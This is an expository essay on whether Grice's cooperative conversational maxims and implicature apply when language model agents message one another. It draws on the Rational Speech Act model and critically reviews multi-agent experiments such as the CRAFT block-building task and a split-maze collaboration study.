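# Do cooperative conversational norms hold when language model agents talk to each other?

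## The conversational norms and how agents exchange messages

People in conversation expect each other, though they seldom say so, to say what they believe, give enough information, keep to the point and speak clearly. The philosopher Paul Grice called the general expectation behind these the cooperative principle, and much of pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what an utterance conveys, starts from his account. Language model agents now write to one another in human languages. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can use tools such as a web search or a code terminal, send messages, and act on what it receives. One agent may search a set of files and report to a second, which edits the code based on that report and passes the result to a third for review. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study by the AI developer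 of agents in shared environments, raises the possibility that communication between agents will come to exceed communication among people and between people and agents. It is an open question whether the expectations people rely on in conversation also hold between agents.

### Grice's principle and the four maxims

Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that talk is normally, to some degree, a joint effort with a purpose, or at least a direction, that the participants accept. Under his cooperative principle, each speaker should make the contribution which that purpose or direction requires at that point in the exchange. Davies (2000) stresses that "cooperative" is a technical term here and does not carry its dictionary sense. Grice placed four headings under the principle, usually known as the maxims.

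Under the maxim of quality, a speaker should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for. Suppose one agent writes to another, "The login tests pass." It has met the maxim if it ran the tests and they passed. If it only read the code and predicted that they would pass, it lacked adequate evidence, even if the tests do pass.

Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. For example, an agent that is about to rename a function asks which files call it. The reply "auth.py, session.py and admin.py, and no others" is enough. "Several files" is too little, and the full text of all three is too much. Grice had doubts about the second half of this maxim, since extra information might merely waste time, but he noted that it can also mislead a hearer who assumes it was included for a reason.

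The maxim of relation is "be relevant", though Grice admitted that this short wording hides problems he found very hard. If an agent asks why the login test fails, "The test server's certificate expired yesterday" is relevant, while a remark about spelling mistakes in the documentation is not, even if it is accurate.

The maxim of manner covers how something is said. Speakers should avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief and orderly. An agent that writes "Restart the database, then run the migration script" follows the maxim. If it writes "Run it once it's back up" instead, the next agent has to guess what each "it" refers to.

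Grice gave some maxims more weight than others. He thought a long-winded speaker deserves milder criticism than one who says what he believes is false, and he considered treating truthfulness as a precondition for the other maxims rather than one item on the list. He also worded the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information efficiently, but called that too narrow because people also talk to direct what others do. This matters for agents because much of what they send each other is instruction. Grice thought the same expectations apply outside speech. For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. These expectations also apply when an agent hands over a file.

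Grice's "dull" explanation for why people follow the maxims was that they learn the habit in childhood and would find it laborious to drop. Agents may have picked up a similar habit from human text, but that needs to be tested. For a time Grice was drawn to a second explanation, that conversation rests on a kind of unwritten contract between people who have a common aim and whose contributions depend on each other. He gave it up partly because it fits quarrels and letter writing badly. A report that one agent leaves for another is rather like a letter, since the reader often has no way to ask the writer questions. In the end Grice wanted to show that anyone who cares about the goals of communication has an interest in exchanges that follow the maxims, but he was not sure he could.

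### What a message conveys without stating it

Suppose an agent writes, "Some of the tests passed." The sentence is literally true even if every test passed, but most readers would conclude that at least one failed. Grice called what a speaker conveys without saying it an implicature, and he required that a hearer be able to work it out by an argument. Here, the reader can reason that the writer ran the tests and knows the result, and that "All of the tests passed" would have been more informative and no longer. Nothing suggests that the writer has stopped following the maxims, so it must have avoided "all" because "all" would be false.

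The writer can cancel the inference by adding "in fact, all of them did". The inference also depends on what the writer knew. If it had run only half of the tests, the same words would imply only that it does not know whether all of them pass. *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences* (2012) illustrates this with "Some squirrels hibernate", which can mean different things depending on whether the speaker is an expert or is unsure about squirrels. A downstream agent needs to look for a bug if the message means that some tests failed, but run the remaining tests if it means that the writer does not know.

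Grice distinguished several ways a speaker can fall short of the maxims. A speaker may violate a maxim quietly, as when an agent whose test program crashed on launch writes "Testing is finished". The reader has no cue that anything is missing and is likely to be misled. A speaker may also opt out openly, for example by writing "I can't share the contents of that file". Finally, two maxims may clash. An agent that writes "The fault is somewhere in the payments module" gives the reader less information than it needs, but naming a function would go beyond the agent's evidence. A reader who recognises this infers that the agent doesn't know which function is at fault.

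A speaker flouts a maxim by breaking it so blatantly that the hearer is bound to notice, and conveys something by doing so. Grice's example is a reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and attendance. The agent version would be a reviewer that answers a request to assess a patch with "The indentation is consistent and the file names are spelled correctly." A reader who assumes the reviewer is still cooperating concludes that the patch is bad, but one who takes the reply literally may merge it. Flouting therefore works only if the reader notices the breach and recognizes it as deliberate, whereas a violation misleads only a reader who fails to notice it. Studies of agents often use "flouting" more loosely, for any failure to meet a maxim, whether or not it was intended, so their counts may include failures that weren't meant to convey anything.

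### A model with numbers

Programmers had difficulty implementing Grice's maxims directly because he left them underspecified and overlapping, as Fried, Tomlin and colleagues explain in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022). The Rational Speech Act model produces similar behaviour by simulating a speaker and a listener who reason about each other. Scontras, Tessler and Franke build the model in three steps in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021). In the formulas, $s$ is a possible state of the world, $u$ is an utterance, and $[\![u]\!](s)$ equals 1 if $u$ is true in $s$ and 0 otherwise.

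The literal listener $L_0$ takes the utterance to be true and does nothing more. It starts from its prior beliefs $\pi_0(s)$, strikes out every state in which the utterance is false, and rescales what is left so that it adds up to 1:

$$L_0(s \mid u) = \frac{\pi_0(s)\,[\![u]\!](s)}{\sum_{s'} \pi_0(s')\,[\![u]\!](s')}$$

The speaker $S_1$ knows the state and prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to it, minus a cost $C(u)$ for length or effort:

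$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how reliably the speaker picks the best option. At zero it chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows it almost always takes the best one. The pragmatic listener $L_1$, with prior beliefs $\pi_1(s)$ of its own, then asks in which states such a speaker would have chosen these words:

$$L_1(s \mid u) = \frac{\pi_1(s)\,S_1(u \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} \pi_1(s')\,S_1(u \mid s')}$$

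In an example with three tests, 0, 1, 2 or 3 may have passed, and the listener initially considers all four outcomes equally likely. The speaker can say "none", "some" or "all", with no penalty for any of them, and $\alpha = 1$. "Some" is true in three of the outcomes, so the literal listener gives each of them 1/3. "All" is true only when three passed. If three did pass, "all" scores 1 for the speaker and "some" scores 1/3. Scaling these scores to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 3/4 for "all" and 1/4 for "some". If one or two passed, "some" is the only true option.

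| Number of tests that passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "some" | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Speaker's chance of writing "some" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "some" | 0 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |

The pragmatic listener has lowered its probability that all three tests passed from 1/3 to 1/9, based only on the writer's choice of word. With a more careful writer, at $\alpha = 4$, the probability drops to 1/165. A strong prior belief that all three passed can keep the probability high. Suppose the pragmatic listener starts out 90% sure of this, with the remaining 10% split evenly between one and two passes, while $\alpha = 1$ and the literal listener is the same as before. "Some" then lowers its confidence only to about 69%, so it still thinks all three tests probably passed.

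This inference assumes that the writer saw all the results. If it checked only two of three tests and both passed, it can't safely write "all", so its choice of "some" is little evidence that the third test failed. In *Knowledge and Implicature* (2013), Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested this effect on fifty people recruited online. Participants read, for example, that Laura had received three letters of a kind that almost always contains a check, and that she had looked at one, two or all three before saying that some of them had checks inside. They then divided $100 in bets among the possible numbers of checks. They bet less on three checks than on two when Laura had looked at all three letters, but not when she had looked at only one or two. (This comparison excludes participants who did not accept the premise about what Laura knew.) To interpret "some", a reader therefore needs to know what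 the writer examined, and an agent's message may not include that.

With flat priors, the speaker's formula factors into three parts: whether the utterance is true, how many states it rules out, and how little effort it takes. Scontras and colleagues match these to the maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. Relation has no term in the basic version, but it comes in when the speaker is answering a particular question. In *RSA models of scalar implicature*, Schwarz gives the example "We have apple juice." As a reply to "What kind of juice do you have?", it suggests that there is no orange juice. As a reply to "Do you have apple juice?", it doesn't. An agent that reads a report without the request that prompted it lacks information it needs to make this kind of inference.

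*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that the model's literal listener has no clear place in Grice's account, and that a speaker who plans for such a listener is naive rather than pragmatic. Fried and colleagues point out that the speaker chooses from a fixed list of utterances and that most applications stop after one turn. Long exchanges between agents are not much like this. The model also isn't evidence about what goes on inside a language model, but it is useful as a yardstick because it quantifies how much a reader should infer from a certain kind of writer's choice of words.

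### Who can see what

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system as several instances of a model that run with separate conversation contexts and are coordinated by ordinary code. The context is the text a model can read when it writes, so an agent doesn't know what another has read or done unless that information is passed to it. How much an agent has to infer from a message therefore depends on what else is in its context. A single agent keeps its intermediate reasoning in one continuous chain, while agents working in sequence have to turn it into explicit messages. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses this contrast to isolate the benefits and drawbacks of passing messages.

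Most of the evidence on agents comes from four arrangements. In a pipeline, each agent works from the previous agent's output. An orchestrator divides a task among subagents and collects their reports. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. On a shared message board, any agent can post and read. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) defines the first three as exact rules for what enters each agent's context, and the table follows those rules for one round of work.

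| Arrangement | What the reader receives | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | The output of the agent just before it | Anything from further back that this agent did not repeat |
| Orchestrator with subagents | The orchestrator gets every subagent's report; a subagent gets the orchestrator's last message | For the orchestrator, any step a report leaves out; for a subagent, what the other subagents found |
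| Debate | Answers already given in this round, and all answers from earlier rounds | Evidence that an agent had but left out of its answer |
| Shared message board | Whatever other agents have posted | Work that nobody posted |

Real systems don't always fit the definitions of Zhao and colleagues, in which agents pass on their reasoning for the round, so a reader can look for the weak step. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, subagents work in their own context, return results to a single parent, and cannot talk to each other. Two systems called "orchestrator with subagents" can therefore differ greatly in how much the reader has to take on trust. Osmani, in *Claude Code Swarms*, contrasts these subagents with the tool's agent teams, whose members message one another directly and share a task list. The orchestrator design deserves the most attention in practice. *Forms of LLM-Integrated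 Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) cites studies of one platform where it was one of the two most frequent designs, along with a simpler one in which a router sends each request to the right specialist.

Shared boards that hold more than messages have an advantage, because agents can check some of the claims posted there. In the coding system of *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), agents can see what their peers are working on and correct earlier findings. The shared record includes the state of the code as well as text, so an agent that doubts "the tests pass" can run the tests. Boards can also be very large. In November 2026, Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with general tools and a shared database. At that size, no agent can check everything it reads, so for most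 posts it will have to assume that the writer had grounds.

### Three questions to test, and an objection

Whether cooperative norms hold between agents involves three questions. The first is whether agents follow the norms when they write, which a researcher can check by comparing a message with the log of what its writer did. The second is whether agents assume the norms when they read. A researcher can test this by keeping the facts fixed, changing either the wording or what the reader knows about the writer's access, and seeing whether the reader acts differently. The third is whether the system's result depends on agents following or assuming the norms. Testing this requires comparing finished work with and without messages that meet the norms, though at least one theorem also ties the maxims to success in a shared task.

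An agent can write truthfully and still be misread by another agent. In the three-test example, a writer who picks at random among the true statements writes "some" half of the time when all three tests passed. A reader who sees "some" from this writer should give a probability of 1/5 to a full pass. A reader who expects the careful writer with $\alpha = 4$ gives it 1/165 and looks for a bug that, one time in five, does not exist. If the reader can rerun the tests, correcting the mistake takes a few seconds and the finished work is unharmed. A study showing that agents write truthfully therefore does not show that other agents read them correctly. There is a good deal of evidence from agents that report to people, but it bears mainly on writing. Even there it may not transfer, because a model may write differently for a person than for another agent.

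Some readers will object that conversational norms don't apply to machines, because they bind only speakers who have beliefs and intentions. Grice's definitions rely on both. His first maxim of Quality forbids saying what one *believes* to be false, and an implicature requires a speaker who thinks the hearer can work it out. If an agent has no beliefs, it cannot lie or hint, and its output can violate a maxim only in a figurative sense. Some older formal languages for software agents dealt with this by stipulating the sender's beliefs in the definition of each message type.

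Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the maxims to systems that talk with people. They prefer to read their own claims in a non-intentional sense and stay agnostic about whether such systems have minds. The same approach works for agents that write to each other, and it is enough for most of what needs measuring. We can check a log to see whether an agent that reported passing tests ran them, and we can tell whether a message contained what the next agent needed from what that agent then does. The Rational Speech Act listener, too, needs only the probability that a writer produces certain words in a certain state, which anyone can estimate by counting.

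The drawback of this reply is that, without intentions, researchers can tell a flout from a quiet violation, or either from an honest mistake, only by how the message looks and what it leads to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that what counts as enough information, or as relevant, varies with the kind of conversation, which would be a difficulty even if the question of minds were settled. A researcher who scores agents against the maxims has to decide first what the exchange was for, and two researchers who decide differently can give the same message different marks.

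## A test of the four maxims in a shared building task

Few experiments measure the harm done by breaking a maxim when every speaker and listener is an agent. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, ran one in which three agents tell a fourth how to build a block structure that none of them has seen in full. They also state a theorem that links the maxims to success in such a task. *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (2025) had applied the maxims to goal-directed work with GPT-4, but VanderHoeven and colleagues knew of no earlier study with several agents.

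### The game

The task comes from *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, in which Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) recorded ten groups of four people. In each group, three directors each had a picture of one side of a Lego structure. The fourth member, the builder, had no picture and was the only one allowed to touch the blocks. One group failed. The other nine averaged about seven minutes, 190 utterances and 33 builder actions.

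In *CRAFT*, Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026) describe a text-only simulator of the same name that puts language models in these roles. The board is a three-by-three grid, and each cell holds a stack of up to three blocks. Blocks come in five colours and two sizes, and a large block covers two neighbouring cells. Each director receives a description of one wall of the target (left, far or right), and everyone sees the current board. Each turn, the directors write three instructions, and the builder either follows one of them by placing or removing a single block or asks for clarification. A move fails if it is illegal, for example if nothing supports the new block. The game ends after 20 turns.

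VanderHoeven and colleagues kept 20 structures for testing and played each one twice in most conditions. Some games began with an empty board, and others with one or two layers, or one director's wall, already built. The main measure is completion, the percentage of the target that has the right block at the right height. They report the gain in completion since the start of the game. Each turn also gets a correctness score from 0 to 6. A failed move scores 0, a request for clarification 1 and a legal move at least 2. The other points depend on whether the move fits the target and the director's view, whether the structure so far is free of errors, and whether the directors agreed.

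### Two conditions for a usable instruction

The theorem concerns "fully actionable" instructions, meaning those that let the builder do what the director's private information calls for. Let $P$ be the facts that follow from the director's private view, $B$ the facts already true of the board, and $U$ everything the message asserts, on all of its possible readings. The first condition is that everything asserted is true of the director's view and at least some of it is new:

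$$U \subseteq P \quad\text{and}\quad U \not\subseteq B$$

The second is that the message covers the whole gap between the view and the board and adds nothing from outside the view:

$$\frac{|U \cap P|}{|U \cup (P \setminus B)|} = 1$$

Suppose a director privately knows four facts that the board does not yet show. If it states three of them, the fraction is 3/4. If it also states a falsehood, the fraction falls to 3/5, and the first condition fails as well.

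| What the director asserts | Ratio | First condition |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four facts | 1/4 | met |
| Three of the four | 3/4 | met |
| Three of the four and one falsehood | 3/5 | broken |
| All four | 4/4 | met |
| All four and two true facts the board already shows | 6/6 | met |

According to the theorem, a message meets both conditions if and only if it follows all four maxims. VanderHoeven and colleagues assign quality and relation to the first condition, and quantity and manner to the second. They predict that breaches of quality or relation lead to failed moves, because the instruction has no true target, and that breaches of quantity or manner lead to legal but wrong moves. A more capable builder should make up for padding, omissions and ambiguity, but not for a falsehood.

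### How much the theorem proves

The theorem is true by definition for three of the four maxims. The appendix defines quality as $U \subseteq P$ and relation as $U \not\subseteq B$, which are the two halves of the first condition. It defines quantity as asserting everything in $P \setminus B$ and nothing outside $P$, and the ratio equals 1 exactly when both hold. A derivation in which the maxims emerged from agents trying to succeed together would be stronger support, and *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* cites earlier work of that kind.

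The definitions also overlap. The quantity rule against padding and the quality rule have the same wording, "asserting nothing outside $P$". Padding with true facts carries no penalty, as the last row of the table shows, although Grice worried about that kind of padding.

The equivalence fails for manner. Suppose a director's wall lacks only a small red block on top of each of its two corner stacks, and the director writes "Put a small red block on top of the corner stack." The message has two readings, both true of the view, and together they cover the whole gap. The ratio is 2/2, so the message counts as fully actionable even though it is ambiguous. If one reading were false, the message would break the first condition too, because $U$ contains every reading. Omission is therefore the only breach of quantity or manner that affects the second condition alone.

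The theorem requires a speaker to say everything at once. A director facing an empty board has nine positions to describe and reaches a ratio of 1 only if it describes them all in one message. The appendix refines the formula by subtracting what the director said in earlier turns, but the message must still cover everything that remains. If the director in the table has already reported two of its four facts and now reports a third, it scores 1/2. Yet the builder can move only one block per turn, and CRAFT prompts directors to focus on one step or a few. A director that follows this prompt will rarely write a fully actionable message until its wall is almost finished. Grice, as quoted in *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), asked only for what is required "for the current purposes of the exchange", and by that standard one clear instruction is enough for one move.

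The appendix has a second version of the theorem that fits the game better. In this version, a message is actionable if it changes the listener's beliefs about the world and lowers its uncertainty about the goal. Suppose the builder thinks each of the four facts is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the others, which gives it 4 bits of uncertainty. Three true reports reduce this to 1 bit, so the message that scored 3/4 and failed the strict test passes this one. The proof still treats withheld information as a violation, but according to a later remark, breaches of quantity and manner only remove the guarantee that uncertainty will fall.

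The predictions about failed moves need separate evidence, because a false instruction can still produce a legal move. If the target has a red block at the bottom left, an instruction to put a blue block there on an empty board is wrong, but the move will succeed. The first condition also compares a message with the director's view, which can be misleading. A large block that turns a corner looks small to a director who sees only one end of it, so the director can describe its view accurately and still ask for the wrong block.

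### What separating the information cost

The table gives the average gain in completion, in percentage points, when the same model played every role. Games started about 30% complete on average.

| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One builder with all three views and suggested moves | 62.4 | 63.5 |
| Directors and builder, all with all three views | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| Separated views, standard prompt, with exploration tool | 5.8 | 6.5 |
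| Separated views, standard prompt, no tool | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Separated views, literal prompt, with tool | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Separated views, literal prompt, no tool | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Separated views, pragmatic prompt, with tool | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Separated views, pragmatic prompt, no tool | −0.1 | 2.5 |

By far the largest drop, about 50 points, comes when directors join the game, while everyone can still see everything. VanderHoeven and colleagues attribute it to noisy communication between the agents. However, the lone builder also received three suggested moves per turn, derived by the simulator from the real target, and the informed team did not. According to Nath and colleagues in *CRAFT*, the simulator has already checked that each suggestion makes progress, so a builder that picked one at random would advance on nearly every turn without reading anything. The suggestions even cover two inner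 stacks that, according to the builder's prompt, no director can see. The study did not test a lone builder with all three views and no suggestions, so its results don't show how much of the drop comes from having to communicate.

Another experiment with the simulator suggests that the list matters a great deal. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) kept the views separate but gave the builder a list of up to eight verified moves each turn. With GPT-4.1-mini as the directors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 48 and 46 points as builders. Even Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gained 17 points without any training on the task, about twice the best result for separated views in the table. The comparison is rough because the structures and most of the builders differ between the two studies.

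The further loss from separating the views is smaller and less certain. For GPT-5.4-mini, the gain falls from 16.1 to 6.5 points, a drop of about 2.6 standard errors, assuming the two sets of games are independent. For GPT-4.1-mini, it falls from 10.1 to 5.8, which is within one standard error. VanderHoeven and colleagues also ran 200 games with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 other structures to produce training data. Those games gained 10.7 points on average, slightly more than the fully informed team gained on the test set, so it is unclear whether separating the views reduced this model's gain at all.

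Results also differed widely by starting position, which the averages don't show. In those 200 games, teams gained 28 points from an empty board, gained only 3 when the first layer was already in place, and lost 5 when two layers were, because they took apart blocks that were already correct.

### Prompts and the exploration tool

VanderHoeven and colleagues tested whether the builder was a literal or a pragmatic listener by adding one of two instructions to its prompt. The literal instruction was to take each message at face value. The pragmatic instruction was to infer what it could and to consider which director was most informative, whether anything was false or misleading, whether the dialogue stayed on the task, and whether any words were unclear. If a builder improves with the pragmatic instruction, it presumably wasn't already interpreting messages that way.

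With GPT-4.1-mini in every role and the exploration tool on, the pragmatic prompt raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points ($p \approx 0.05$). With GPT-5.4-mini as the directors and GPT-4.1-mini still as the builder, the prompt made almost no difference (7.9 against 8.4). VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1-mini interprets messages from other GPT-4.1-mini agents rather literally, and that GPT-5.4-mini writes messages that even a literal reader can follow.

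That is possible, but the evidence is weak. The first result was the only one of eight comparisons with the standard prompt to reach the 0.05 threshold. Even if none of the prompts had any effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. The advantage also depended on the wording. In small follow-up tests with one structure per starting position, a second pair of prompts favoured the pragmatic version by 6.8 points to 4.5, and a third pair favoured the literal version by 9.3 to 4.8. Without the tool, the pragmatic prompt did worse than the standard one in both columns of the table. Part of the problem may be that the prompt tells the builder to check whether the directors are following the maxims, whereas Grice's listener assumes that they are and draws inferences from that assumption.

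The exploration tool had a clearer effect. It tries out each director's instruction and returns the estimated progress towards the target, so that the builder can pick the best. Gains were higher with the tool in all nine pairings of models and prompts, and significantly so in seven. The simulator computes progress from the hidden target, so the tool gives the builder information it could not get by reasoning about the directors' words. The improvement therefore reflects access to feedback more than pragmatics, although VanderHoeven and colleagues describe the tool as an approximation of what a pragmatic listener should do. In practice an agent might get similar feedback by running a test suite, if someone has written one that covers the goal.

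### Training the directors

VanderHoeven and colleagues also tried to improve the speakers. They collected 6,201 examples from the 200 training games. Each example paired an instruction the builder had acted on with one it had passed over in the same turn. They trained small open models from the Qwen and Llama families on these examples, first to imitate the chosen instructions and then, by two other methods, to prefer them over the rejected ones.

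The directors' messages became much more accurate. A language model checked colour, size and layer in a sample of ten games, and Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct details rose from 57% to between 85% and 96%, depending on the method. Building improved much less, and imitation alone often made it slightly worse. Direct preference optimisation, one of the preference methods, recovered the loss when the builder had a literal or pragmatic prompt, but VanderHoeven and colleagues call its gains fragile. One Llama director kept telling the builder to place and remove the same few blocks. With GPT-5.4-mini as the builder, most differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

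Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from a lenient judge. GPT-4.1-mini judged that the most accurate Qwen director named the right layer 90% of the time, while GPT-5.4-mini put the figure at 49%. Training the listener might be more promising. In *ECHO*, Nath and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter builder for the progress it made in each turn. It came close to the two Claude models, though it too could choose from suggested moves.

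### The maxims one by one

To compare the maxims, VanderHoeven and colleagues sorted the moves by whether the instruction behind each move had broken a given maxim. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for GPT-4.1-mini as the builder and the second for GPT-5.4-mini.

| Maxim | What stood for a breach | Size of the effect | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Wrong colour, size or layer | Correlation between accurate details and correctness: 0.06; 0.07 | $p < 0.001$ for both |
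| Quantity | Longer messages | Correlation between length and failed moves: −0.07; −0.02 | $p < 0.01$; not significant |
| Relation | Following a director whose wall is already complete | Successful moves: 73% down to 48%; 82% down to 65% | $p = 0.031$; $p = 0.007$ |
| Manner | Following a director who gave two instructions in one turn | Successful removals: 100% to 98%; 99% to 99% | Not significant |

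For the maxim of quality, moves succeeded more often when the instruction had more details right. Getting the size right mattered most, perhaps because a large block fills two cells at once. The link with correctness was real but tiny. The comparison between builders fits the prediction that a capable listener cannot repair a falsehood. Across all the experiments, 23% of GPT-4.1-mini's moves fell in the lowest scoring band, which holds failures and requests for clarification, against 9% for GPT-5.4-mini. The share in the top band hardly changed, at 25% and 26%. The newer model made a legal move more often, but it was seldom the right one. It may simply have understood the stacking rules better, which would produce the same pattern.

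In the appendix to VanderHoeven and colleagues' paper, the only significant overall correlation between message length and failure is negative, so longer messages went with slightly fewer failed moves. This conflicts with their description of the quantity result, in which longer messages from the untrained Qwen director led to more failures, which they attribute to padding. The correlation for that director is positive but not significant. Length is a poor measure of quantity anyway, since a 20-word message can contain everything the builder needs while a 300-word message omits an essential detail.

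The maxim of relation has the largest measured effect. Once a director's wall is complete, any change can only damage it, but directors kept asking for changes. When builders followed these directors, their success rate was 17 to 25 percentage points lower than when they followed someone else. The drop varied a lot between directors. With GPT-4.1-mini building, success fell from 79% to 30% for one of the trained Qwen directors but stayed about the same for GPT-5.4-mini. A complete wall already has the maximum of three blocks on every stack, so it is puzzling that more than 70% of the placements counted as breaches succeeded. Either the builders put those blocks somewhere else or the method for matching moves to directors is imprecise.

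The test of manner barely measures clarity, because two instructions in one turn may both be clear. Many of these cases may have arisen because the simulator can draw the same director twice in a turn. Two instructions also cover more of the gap than one, so the theorem's ratio would often favour them. Nearly every removal succeeded in both groups, which left little room for an effect to appear.

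VanderHoeven and colleagues rank the maxims by harm as quality, relation, quantity and manner, based on statistical significance, which depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the effect. The quality analysis pools individual moves, whereas the relation test compares averages for five directors, so quality can get a smaller $p$-value even if its link is much weaker. The effects are on different scales, so they can't be ranked exactly by size, but no figure for quality matches a loss of 17 to 25 points. An agent team with limited time for checking might do better to check first for instructions about work that is already finished.

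### How far the results carry

All the models in the main experiments were small, but the original CRAFT experiments suggest that larger ones would not necessarily do better. In those experiments, Nath and colleagues tested 15 models as directors, always with GPT-4o-mini as a builder that received suggested moves. Starting from an empty board, teams directed by Gemini-3-Flash completed 72% of the structure and teams directed by the small Mistral-7B completed 67%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's teams completed only 33%. Proprietary models scored higher than open ones on the quality of their individual messages, yet their teams made less progress. The proprietary directors, each correcting the board from its own side, ordered too many removals, and the builder used up its turns undoing work.

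In the same data, directors whose messages added more new information tended to have less successful teams (a correlation of −0.62 across the 15 models). Team success correlated positively with whether the directors' messages, taken together, were enough to identify a correct move (0.67). Three speakers can each follow Grice's maxims reasonably well and still give the listener conflicting instructions, and the maxims don't determine which speaker to follow. People in the Lego task dealt with such conflicts by asking. In one recorded exchange, the group went through more than 20 short questions and corrections before the builder removed a single block. The builder in the CRAFT experiments asked for clarification at most once in about 400 turns. VanderHoeven and colleagues count a request for clarification as a failed move in their failure rates, although it is often the most cooperative response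 to an unclear instruction.

The maxim comparisons are also observational. VanderHoeven and colleagues sorted messages that the directors happened to write, on boards that differed in other ways too, even though they had chosen a simulator because recordings of people cannot show what would have happened if someone had spoken more or less cooperatively. A cleaner test would give the builder the same instruction twice on one saved board, once as written and once with a single detail changed. It should also leave out the exploration tool, which the builder had throughout the maxim comparisons. A builder that can try out an instruction against the hidden target can reject many bad ones before acting, so these figures may understate how much a broken maxim reduces the performance of an agent that has only the message.

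## What agents leave for each other to infer

The directors and the builder in the building task could see the same board, so a director could write "the corner stack" and expect the builder to find it. People often shorten instructions like this, in keeping with Grice's maxim of quantity. This is riskier for agents, which often share only the message.

### Leaving out what the listener knows

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) measured how well people fill in such gaps under time pressure. Each of 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers, six for each of four delivery drones, and had to click on any that crossed a danger threshold. Before each scene, a briefing covered either most or few of the problems to come, and during the scene a voice assistant gave alerts. For about half of the participants, the assistant named problems in full ("drone 3, battery low"), in the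 order they arose. For the rest, it kept track of what the listener should already know and sometimes said only "battery low". The assistant planned its alerts with a version of the Rational Speech Act model.

Participants clicked correctly at the first attempt 92.7% of the time after a shortened alert, compared with the 29.0% expected of a listener who went only by its words. They also did so about half a second sooner than after a full alert, because a short alert took 1.7 seconds to say and a full one 2.8. Participants caught 85.8% of problems with the planner and 78.5% with the assistant that named everything. That assistant used up its speaking time early and gave no alerts for the problems that arose last, while the planner covered 83% of them. Das and colleagues point out that shorter wording may not account for the whole gain, because the planner also chose different problems and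 different moments to speak. Some of the accuracy probably came from the screen, since anyone who heard "battery low" could check the four battery readings.

How well a listener understands an ambiguous message depends on what it already knows. Suppose a briefing has left the listener 85% sure that drone 3's battery will fail, with 5% for each of the other three drones. "Battery low" fits all four equally well, so it doesn't change these probabilities, and the listener picks drone 3. A listener without the briefing gives each drone 25%. If the speaker wrongly assumes that this second listener heard the briefing, it will expect the message to be understood, but the listener will usually pick the wrong drone.

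By default, agents with separate contexts don't share what each has read. An orchestrator may have read the user's request and twenty files before it writes to a subagent that has read none of them. The two may run on the same model and so have the same general knowledge, but that doesn't tell the subagent which of several bugs "the bug" refers to. Writing more doesn't reliably prevent misunderstandings either. Das and colleagues cite research showing that language models describe things in more detail than people do, yet cause more misunderstandings.

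### Half a map each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested whether agents can build shared context by talking. Two agents each received a text copy of the same six-by-six maze, with question marks over about half the cells. Together the copies showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could write in any format, for up to 50 turns. Another model then extracted the agreed route from the transcript, and the researchers tried it under many coordinate systems to give the agents the benefit of the doubt. The score was the share of the distance to the goal that the agents covered.

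About half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze when working alone with the full map. Most did about as well when they received the two half-maps instead. Almost every model did reliably worse when it had to work with a copy of itself, with one half-map each. The pair together had the same information as the lone agent, so the loss came from having to exchange it. That loss includes mistakes in describing the map as well as failed inferences.

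In one failure, two grok-3 agents exchanged coordinates without stating which order they used. One wrote the row first and the other wrote the column first. They did not notice because the two positions they were most likely to compare, the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), are the same in either order. Swapping the order changes the meaning of 30 of the 36 cells in such a grid, all except those on the diagonal. Both agents ran on the same model, so even copies of one model may choose different conventions.

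Stronger models left less for their partners to infer. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, giving its starting position, asking for the missing cells and proposing the next steps. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini explained what the map symbols meant but set no coordinate system. Together, the two models scored 0.77 on average when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. When o3 wrote second, it partly copied its partner's looser style.

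Davidson and colleagues also had o3 write only the opening message and left the rest of the conversation to two weaker agents. This substantially improved the weaker agents' results, even though o3 had seen only half of the map. The later o3 joined the conversation, the less it helped. Its opening message contained map details and a plan as well as a coordinate system, so the improvement can't be attributed to the coordinate system alone. The result still suggests that agents should agree on what their terms mean before they start, since a misunderstanding is harder to correct once both have built on it.

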